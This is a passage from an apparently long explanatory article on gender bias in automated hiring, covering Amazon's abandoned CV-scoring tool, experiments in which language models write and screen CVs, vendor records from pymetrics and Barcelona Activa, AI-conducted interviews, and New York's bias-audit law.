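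No known report identifies an applicant who lost a job because of the tool, but any women who missed out on interviews at Amazon because of it would probably not have found out. Applicants had no way to know that the software existed, let alone what score it had given them. Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that lawsuits over a failure to hire are very rare, because someone who never got an interview can hardly identify the policy that led to the rejection.

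The case is good evidence that a large technology company can build a tool that penalises signs that an applicant is a woman, apparently without intending to, and then struggle to be sure it has fixed the problem. It doesn't show how common such tools are or how many women they affect. Since the project ended before LLMs came into use for hiring, it also reveals little about how current models score CVs.

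### Amazon's hiring software since then

No former member of the team appears to have described the project publicly under their own name. Amazon has said much more about its newer hiring software than about the old project.

One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the tool for simple tasks, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh would try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Amazon still develops hiring software in the city. Its advert for a job there, *Machine Learning Engineer II, Intelligent Talent Acquisition* (2025), describes the group's goal as matching people to jobs in a way that is "fair and precise".

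A leaked internal Amazon paper from 2021 describes a later system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to the recruiting news site ERE, which relied on reporting by the technology site Recode, the system predicts which applicants will succeed in certain corporate and warehouse jobs and can send them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. It reportedly looks for applications that resemble the CVs of high-performing current employees, which could again disadvantage women in any job where most of those employees are men. According to the paper, the model was about as precise as the manual process and "is not evidencing adverse impact". The quoted passage gives no selection rates, so readers cannot tell whether that was true for each job or only when Amazon pooled the results.

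Amazon has since described similar software on an undated company page. It says that for some types of roles, machine learning identifies candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their CVs, and recruiters review everyone else. So the software does not reject anyone by itself, though it could still give one gender a faster route to an interview. Amazon says that it studies each tool before launch and then monitors it to make sure that outcomes are comparable across gender and race, but it gives no figures.

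A more recent page, which looks ahead to 2026, says that software evaluates how well candidates fit a role during initial screening. Amazon now openly uses software for this task, though it said its recruiters never used the earlier tool to do it. According to the page, candidates who reach an interview with the help of this technology are 24% more likely to succeed in their first round of interviews than those evaluated without it. This suggests that the new software may be better than the old tool at finding suitable people, but the figure does not compare women with men and excludes everyone who never reached an interview. Neither page mentions the project that Dastin described.

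In April 2026 Amazon introduced Connect Talent, hiring software that it sells to other employers. The software helps them screen large numbers of applicants, interviews applicants by voice at any hour and writes notes for recruiters, according to CGTN (2026). An Amazon executive said that applicants would know that AI was screening them. People who sent their CVs to Amazon in 2015 had no way of knowing whether AI was screening them.

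## Experiments in which language models judge men's and women's CVs

Amazon released no test that scored the same CV with and without the word "women's". Anyone can run such a test on a public LLM. Researchers have done so with hundreds of thousands of CVs, but their results conflict. Several well-known chat models gave women slightly higher scores, most of the small open models in another study selected men more often, and an experiment published in November 2026 found a small penalty for whichever gender is the minority in an occupation.

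### From employers to models

Correspondence experiments are older than LLMs. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. The researchers could not send one employer the same CV under two names, because the employer might have noticed.

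That problem disappears with an LLM. The researcher puts a woman's name on one copy of a CV and a man's name on another, then sends each copy with the same job description and instructions in a separate session. Nothing carries over between sessions, so the first copy cannot affect the score of the second. For $n$ CVs, the average gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{w}-Y_i^{m}\right)$$

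where $Y_i^{w}$ is the score of CV $i$ under a woman's name and $Y_i^{m}$ is its score under a man's.

A gap between a man's and a woman's scores can arise by chance, because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. If a model's scores for a single CV had a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100, the gap within one pair of CVs would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points even if the name had no effect, enough to hide a real gap of one point. Over 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the average gap would fall to about 0.04 points. Large experiments can therefore find statistically significant gaps that may be too small to matter to most applicants.

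Researchers also have to decide what to ask the model for. Some ask for a score. Others ask for a yes or no, as in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of men's and women's CVs and compared the rates of "yes". Researchers can also show the model a man's CV and a woman's CV together and make it pick one.

### Results in both directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found an advantage for men. They tested three models that turn a text into an embedding rather than a written verdict. They simulated an employer's selection by comparing each CV's embedding with that of a job description and choosing the closest matches, much as a search engine retrieves documents. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%.

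The percentages are shares of 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. There was a statistically significant difference favouring men's names in 14 tests and women's names in three, and no significant difference in the other ten. The percentages don't mean that men got 51.9% of the places, or that the typical difference was large.

Chat models gave the opposite result. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five of them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned gender and race. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but Black men scored lower than comparable candidates. At a given cut-off, the differences changed a candidate's chance of selection by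 roughly one to three percentage points. Comparing all women with all men would not have shown the extra penalty for Black men.

*Auditing large language models*, the published version of Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' study of teaching applications, also reports that models slightly favoured women.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found the most consistent preference for women. Rozado gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one under a man's first name and one under a woman's, and asked it to choose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither gender could benefit from having the stronger CV. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women overall.

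Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi got a very different result in *Who Gets the Callback?*, a 2025 preprint. For each of 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government job portal, they asked six models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get the interview. The models, all open and of modest size, were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 2 9B (The Register, 2025). Most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Ministral recommended the woman for only 1.4% of adverts, Gemma for 87.3%, and Llama 3.1, the closest to an even split, for 41%.

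In *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, Busetta and Campolo tested six models with short descriptions of invented workers. They found no gender bias in any of the models, though three showed signs of ethnic discrimination.

### One model writes the CV and another judges it

These studies all use either finished CVs or none. Many applicants now ask an LLM to write their CV, so bias can enter before any employer is involved. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, examined both the writing and the judging of CVs by LLMs.

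The project began at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024) registered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* before the results were known. Models would write and screen CVs using prompts that described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender. The published experiment used newer models than the studies above: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the models produced 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, which works out at 60 per model for each occupation.

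The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts, so the applicants' careers could not explain differences in the writing. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier on the remaining text. It identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, close to the 83% and 88% that Leininger and colleagues obtained with German CVs written by other models.

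*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) also found that when ChatGPT wrote CVs, it made people with women's names younger and less experienced than people with men's names. When it rated CVs, it gave older men the highest marks. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. An applicant can prevent the errors in generated CVs by supplying her own dates, but a tool that fills gaps in a thin CV could understate her experience by years.

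#### The screening stage

In the *PNAS* experiment, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold 10% of the jobs or fewer. In occupations where women hold over 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, as in the earlier example of engineering and nursing.

A gap at this stage could come from the stated gender or from the way the first model wrote the CV. The design separated the two. These invented scores show how that works:

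| | Presented as a woman | Presented as a man |
|---|---|---|
| CV written for a woman | 78 | 79 |
| CV written for a man | 79 | 80 |

In a hypothetical example, a woman with the CV written for her scores 78, and a man with the CV written for him scores 80. A man with the woman's CV would score 79, so one point of the gap comes from the stated gender and the other from the text. Hiding gender from the screening model would remove only the first point. In the real experiment, both the stated gender and the wording affected the scores, so a woman in a male-dominated occupation could lose points for each.

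The researchers also simulated a first round of selection. In occupations where under 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. Whether a gap of this size meets the four-fifths rule depends on the share of applicants the employer lets through. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.90. If 20% of men and 15.2% of women pass, it is 0.76. With a 4.8-point gap, the ratio falls below the rule's threshold of 0.80 whenever fewer than 24% of men pass, which is common when an employer has many applicants for each job.

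#### Pay

The models also recommended salaries. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the recommended salaries were 1.6% lower on average for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of $5,000, the difference is about $79, or nearly $950 a year. It reached about $186 a month in occupations where the actual gender pay gap is especially large.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these differences are far smaller than the real pay gap. They could still widen it, because a woman may take the model's salary figure as a neutral estimate of what the job is worth and ask for less, without seeing the figure a man would have got.

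An October 2026 study from Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender, according to Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026). A model can therefore affect a woman's pay even if the employer has never used one.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them rarely isolates a cause.

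| Study | Models | Task | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match CVs to job descriptions | Men favoured more often |
| An and colleagues | 5 chat models | Score CVs | Women favoured; Black men penalised |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Several chat models | Score teaching applications | Women slightly favoured |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | Choose between two CVs | Women favoured |
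| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 small open models | Choose a man or a woman for an advert | Men favoured by most models |
| *Automating inequality?* | 6 chat models from 2025–26 or slightly earlier | Write, then score CVs | Near zero; minority gender penalised |

#### The model

The choice of model matters. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave all six models the same adverts and the same question, so the range from 1.4% to 87.3% must come from the models. A study that tested only Gemma would have reported a strong bias in favour of women.

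It also makes sense that Wilson and Caliskan's results differ. An embedding model only measures how similar two texts are, so the associations between names and occupations that it learned from ordinary writing can directly affect the ranking. A chat model writes an assessment, and its developer has usually trained it to avoid writing anything that sounds prejudiced. But the results don't simply divide into embedding models that favour men and chat models that favour women, since Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also used chat models.

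#### Choosing or scoring

Making a model choose between CVs can turn a tiny preference into a large one. The models Rozado tested clearly favoured women when they had to pick one of two CVs, but when they rated each CV separately, women's average advantage was negligible. Suppose a woman's CV scores half a point more on average than an identical man's, and each score varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model picked whichever CV scored higher, the woman would win about 57% of the time, even though the half-point difference could look trivial in a table of average scores.

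The format affects the direction of the bias less. Rozado and the Chaturvedis both forced models to choose between candidates, but got opposite results. One reason may be that Rozado's models were given two CVs, while the Chaturvedis' models were given only the advert and the candidates' genders. A model given only the genders of equally qualified candidates has little basis for choosing except what it has learned about who usually does the job.

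#### Order

Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose whichever candidate came first. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 70% of the time. It would appear strongly biased towards women if the woman always came first, and towards men if the man did. Listing each gender first in half of the comparisons would remove this effect, and the model would pick women 50% of the time.

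Because Rozado swapped the names, the order of the candidates cannot explain the overall preference for women. If anything, it would have hidden some of that preference, because a model that always picked the first candidate would show no gender preference. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a follow-up to Rozado's study, found order effects again and concluded that a model's selections can depend heavily on how the prompt is laid out. This could matter more to an applicant than gender. If an employer gives a model CVs in alphabetical order, applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet might have an advantage, whatever their gender.

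#### Names or stated gender

A name may suggest age, class, religion or ethnicity as well as gender, so a difference in how a model rates "Emily" and "Jamal" can't be attributed to gender alone. Stating the candidate's gender avoids this problem, but real CVs in many countries don't include it, and including it draws the model's attention to the trait being tested.

In Rozado's experiment, adding a gender field to the CVs increased the preference for women. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men's and women's CVs equally often. When the *PNAS* team used names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 switched to recommending more. The way gender is indicated can therefore change the size of a gap and sometimes its direction,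 but it can't explain why studies that all used names disagree.

#### The mix of occupations

Carrasco Farré argues that the pattern in the *PNAS* study explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. If models penalise women in men's occupations and men in women's occupations, the average gap between men's and women's scores depends on which occupations a researcher picks. If the penalty were 2.7% in either direction, for example, women would score 1.6% lower on average in a study of eight male-dominated occupations and two female-dominated ones, and 1.6% higher if the proportions were reversed.

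Several other studies fit this account. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-dominated ones. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) gave a model over 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs in six occupational categories, changing only the name and the reported gender. Their paper, *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, reports that women's CVs scored higher in traditionally masculine roles when presented as men's. Gaebler and colleagues studied applications for teaching jobs, which women mostly hold in the United States, so the account would predict a slight preference for women.

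The idea that models copy the labour market doesn't explain all the results. The models Rozado tested favoured women across a list of 70 professions that included many male-dominated ones. The Mexican model favoured women for the post of chief financial officer, which is not traditionally a woman's job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes an earlier benchmark called JobFair that tested ten models on anonymised real CVs in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of them were biased against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three, including construction, where a model that simply copied the labour market would not penalise them. The Japanese study suggests that the direction of the bias may also depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

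#### Correction during training

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training, the further training developers give a model after its initial training on text, made the models they tested favour women. Developers want to remove prejudice against women and may overcorrect. This would explain why the preference appears even for construction jobs, which are stereotypically male.

Gaebler and colleagues only hypothesise that post-training is a cause of gender bias in how models judge CVs. The best test is to give models the same CVs before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined 29 models and 177 occupations and concluded that this kind of training makes gender matter more in hiring decisions. Their finding supports the hypothesis, but it does not mean that every model favours women.

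Newer training methods may also correct gender bias more precisely. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 model versions across 40 occupations and found less gender bias in recent versions, but still found bias related to where candidates had studied. The Bocconi project may show a similar change. In a December 2024 seminar abstract for *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues reported that the models discriminated against women. The version published two years later, which used newer models, found almost no average gender gap. The team may also have changed other parts of the experiment, which could explain the difference.

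The model and the occupation are the best supported of these explanations, because researchers have varied each while holding the rest of the experiment constant. Post-training is a plausible reason for the differences between models. A forced choice makes a preference easier to see but does not determine which gender it favours.

### Can an employer ask the model to be fair?

Employers can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore gender, and Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on such instructions. In the *PNAS* experiment, most of the bias remained after the researchers asked for gender neutrality.

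Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation, including those where women already had an advantage. The increase was over seven times the 2.7% penalty that the request might have been meant to correct. An employer who used such a prompt would be treating men worse because of their gender, which is direct discrimination, and the prompt would be a written record of it.

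Together, the two results suggest that prompts are poorly suited to making small corrections. A model can follow an instruction to change women's scores, but it has no way to determine that the right change is two points up for a woman applying to be an electrician and two points down for one applying to be a nurse. An instruction to be neutral may also fail. If the model's associations affect how it assesses a CV, the score it would label neutral may be the one it already gives, so the instruction may change nothing.

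Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told models to answer as people with different personality traits, and found that the models made less stereotyped recommendations when given less agreeable personas. Nobody has shown that assigning such personas reliably reduces stereotyping in practice.

When the *PNAS* researchers gave the models details of a candidate's education and experience, the CVs generated for women and men became more alike because the models had less to invent. Applicants can therefore get a better CV by supplying these details, but doing so did not remove the bias when the models screened CVs.

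The Manhattan Institute report recommends hiding gender from the screening model, and Rozado's "Candidate A" test shows that this can work when two CVs are otherwise identical. It works less well when the rest of the text differs. A classifier could still identify the candidate's gender in 81% of the *PNAS* CVs after the researchers had removed direct references to it, and in Gaebler and colleagues' study, blinding hardly changed the impact ratios. The Manhattan Institute therefore advises employers to keep monitoring results for each group even after they hide gender.

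Employers need to test any remedy separately for each occupation, because opposite gaps in different jobs can average out to zero.

### How far the results carry over to real hiring

Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers use the models in these experiments, or with what prompts. Rochana Chaturvedi told The Register that companies usually don't disclose which models they have adopted. A commercial tool may combine an LLM with keyword filters, minimum requirements and scoring rules, any of which could change the result. Vendors also replace their models often, so a test can go out of date within months. The models that An and colleagues tested were old when *Automating inequality?* appeared, and several of the models in that study now have successors.

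The larger problem is that a name-swapping test keeps the rest of the CV fixed, while real women's and men's CVs differ. Suppose a model adds one point for a woman's name and subtracts five for a career break. In a name-swapping test, it would favour women. But if 40% of women and 10% of men have taken a break, women gain one point and lose two on average, while men lose half a point, which leaves women half a point behind. The test would correctly measure how the model responds to names but give a misleading picture of who gets interviews.

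The *PNAS* study comes closer to real conditions because its CVs differ in wording as well as in the stated gender. But an LLM wrote all of them, whereas real employers receive both AI-written and human-written CVs. Privacy International found that the platforms it tested scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If women and men use AI to write their CVs at different rates, that preference could itself create a gender gap, which an experiment with only AI-written CVs would not detect.

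The *PNAS* experiments were also in English and used the American labour market as their reference. They did not follow anyone through a real recruitment process or measure lost wages, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out. The 4.8-point gap comes from a simulated selection round in which no recruiter could overrule the score.

These tests also cannot detect people who never apply. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, argue that LLMs may affect hiring most before any screening, by changing who applies. Their experiment examined how people's decisions to apply depend on whether a human or an LLM will evaluate them and whether the evaluator knows their gender. If women who expect an unfair score don't apply, even a model that treats every CV equally will have fewer women to recommend.

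## Records from hiring systems in use

Researchers need records from the companies that make or use hiring software to learn what happened to real applicants, because experiments with invented or altered CVs can't show this. Few researchers have obtained such records. In the largest set so far, the software recommended women and men at almost the same rate overall. It put women at a clear disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the positions that researchers could test.

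### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied records from pymetrics, an American company that screens applicants with online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through pymetrics for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, altruism and planning. To build a model for a position, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the same games. It then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. Applicants who play like the staff get a score closer to 1. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, and in an average position 58% of applicants do. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejected,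 because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and nobody could have read them all. They could not see whom the employers hired.

A model trained on a mostly male staff could favour men, so pymetrics tests each model on a separate group of people whose gender and race it knows. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, the company retrains it or abandons it. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report that they inspected the source code in 2020 and tried to get a biased model past this check with rigged data, but every attempt failed. The company paid for the audit, but it paid in advance and the auditors kept the right to publish whatever they found. They did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job.

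Passing the check does not guarantee equal results later, since the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the test group. The results still looked fair when pooled across all positions, with the models recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Positions with more equal results had offset these disparities in the pooled figures.

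In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, the researchers write that these tools "increase racial bias". The records can't support this claim because they include no comparison with what human recruiters would have done.

#### The results for gender

Race is the main subject of the study, and the gender results are in an appendix.

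| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.36%) | 0.67% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.47%) | 0.90% |

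Adverse impact on women was rare but severe. The 17 positions where it occurred received 4,825 applications from women. If the models had recommended women at the same rate as men, another 1,218 of them would have passed, so the average gap was about 25 percentage points. The researchers corrected for repeated testing, and chance is unlikely to explain more than one or two of the 17 cases.

The figure for Black women is much higher, at nearly 44% of their applications. This is partly because the researchers used a stricter comparison, measuring each combination of gender and race against the most successful of eight groups instead of four. Overall, the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men, which suggests that the disparity has more to do with race than with gender.

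These results exclude the 52% of applicants whose gender data is missing, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect it. An employer that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to collect it, so the positions with gender data may not be typical.

Researchers at pymetrics had published similar gender results in 2023, based on 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The average impact ratio for women was 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the ratios followed a bell curve, almost none would be below 0.8. For Black candidates, the average of 0.93 also looked reassuring, but the standard deviation was 0.10, which would put about one model in ten below 0.8. That is close to what Bommasani and colleagues later found.

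A low score can also affect more than one application, because the company keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them when that person applies elsewhere. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### When recruiters search for candidates

Recruiters also search databases of CVs, and they are unlikely to see a candidate who ranks far down the results. In 2018 Chen, Ma and colleagues published an audit of CV search on the job sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and recorded the rankings of about 855,000 candidates. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible qualifications. The researchers also ran controlled tests and found that the sites did not use a candidate's apparent gender directly,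 so the gap must have come from other information.

A search engine can correct such a gap by reordering its results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described in 2019 how LinkedIn did this in the search tool it sells to recruiters. The software calculates the gender mix of the candidates who match a search and keeps the mix in the top results close to that. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, about four of the first ten results should be women. Within those limits, candidates with higher scores still come first.

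In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without hurting LinkedIn's business measures, and the company extended the method to all users of the tool. LinkedIn ran this test itself, and more women in the results does not necessarily mean more women hired. The method also defines representative results by the existing pool of candidates, so if only 10% of the engineers who match a search are women, one woman in the first ten results is enough.

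More recent records come from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. The shortlists were less even:

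| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for full-time and better-paid jobs. The gaps varied by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those on shortlists. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of matched candidates, their share was 4.9 points higher on shortlists. This resembles the *PNAS* experiment, in which language models slightly penalised whichever gender was the minority in an occupation.

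The Barcelona records can't show what caused the gaps. They don't include candidates' skills or experience, so they can't rule out that staff shortlisted more men for full-time jobs because more of the men had done similar work. Staff could also filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform ranks people, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the platform's effect from the staff's.

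The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, both rates fell by about half, from roughly 18% to 9%. That decline alone would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points, so women's chances also improved relative to men's, though the reason isn't clear from the records.

### Jobs recommended to women and men

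Job sites also recommend vacancies to people looking for work. Zhang and Kuhn tested these recommendations on four Chinese job boards by creating pairs of fictitious job seekers who differed only in their stated gender, then comparing the jobs recommended to only one member of a pair. Jobs shown only to the women advertised somewhat lower pay, required less experience and came from smaller firms. The wording differed more, with adverts shown only to women containing 0.58 standard deviations more language associated with women.

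The study first circulated in 2022. In a later version, Zhang and Kuhn concluded that the boards produced these gaps mostly by matching a user's stated gender directly with the content of adverts, and that other users' behaviour and recruiters' reactions contributed little. Deleting the gender field might therefore help more on these boards than in a tool that relies on proxies for gender. But the fictitious users had short histories, and months of clicks could give a board more information about a real user's gender.

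### Software compared with human recruiters

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial AI tool with professional recruiters in assessing real applicants for three technology jobs in the United States. The tool and the recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews.

The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on average. The recruiters scored them 0.11 lower, although that gap was not quite statistically significant. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on shortlists based on the recruiters' scores.

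Higher scores for women could mean that the recruiters underrated them or that the AI overrated them. Avery and colleagues checked the applicants' careers a year later and found that the AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. This suggests that the AI's scores were more accurate overall, but it doesn't show whether they were equally accurate for women and men. Other employers' biases may also have affected who had a good job by then.

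The recorded interviews deterred women more than men. Before any scoring, the researchers had randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, in which they answered questions with no interviewer present, a live online interview, or no interview. Recorded interviews reduced the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one, but equally likely to continue when there was no interview. An employer that used both recorded interviews and AI scoring would therefore lose some women before the AI could give them higher scores.

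In a separate survey experiment, people thought that recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and that employers invited more applicants to them, so they expected more competition. Both beliefs were associated with a lower stated willingness to take part among women and men. They may explain why so many people dropped out, but not why more women than men did.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers seems to contradict this. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found that using AI in recruitment narrowed the gender gap in who completed an application. Women said they expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Both findings could be right, because a woman may prefer to have AI judge her answers but still dislike talking to a camera with nobody there. In the same paper, human evaluators rated women lower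 than men until the researchers showed them the applicants' AI scores.

#### Interviews conducted by AI

In a much larger trial, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned most applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and let the rest choose. Human recruiters then evaluated every applicant and decided whom to hire. Of those assigned to the AI, 9.7% got a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a person. Those assigned to the AI were also more likely to start work and to still be in the job a month later.

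About 60% of the applicants were women. The trial's best-known gender result comes from an applicant survey rather than from job offers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian said that applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by a person. Only about 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, women especially felt less judged by the AI, despite no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated. The survey measured how applicants experienced the interviews, and women could have felt more fairly treated without getting more offers.

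*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the trial covered one recruitment company, one country and one type of job. Some applicants also refused to talk to the AI. Refusal may be a bigger problem elsewhere. In *Better Together* (2025), another experiment with AI interviews for real jobs, only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited completed the interview.

Each trial tested one product, so these results do not establish that software generally treats women better than recruiters do. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people working alone.

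### What New York's audits reveal

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is meant to make public the figures on automated hiring tools that researchers otherwise have to request from vendors. A published audit summary gives the impact ratios and the data behind them. It covers what the tool did, but not whom the employer interviewed or hired.

Few employers have published a bias audit. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 5% of them. Of those audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

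The other 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it covers their software. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The high pass rate is just as hard to interpret, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply. The published audits may therefore overrepresent good results.

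Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out audits, argues that the Barcelona system would have passed an audit like New York's. That is true if the auditor looks only at hiring, where the overall figures give women an impact ratio of about 0.93. But New York's audits measure which candidates a tool passes to the next stage. In 2017, when the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, a gap of 6.5 points would have put women's ratio below 0.8. By 2022 the ratio would have been above 0.8. An audit's result can depend on the stage and year it covers, even if the results aren't separated by job.

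### Why outsiders see so little

Employers and vendors hold the records and have little to gain from releasing them. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not block publication. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

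Even an employer or agency that wants to check its own results may lack the data. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the candidates that TalentClue filtered out, and it did not systematically collect information on what employers did with its shortlists. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the same problem in hiring research generally, where the available data cover the early stages and neglect the later ones. Researchers can find that a tool recommended equal shares of women and men without knowing whether employers hired equal shares.

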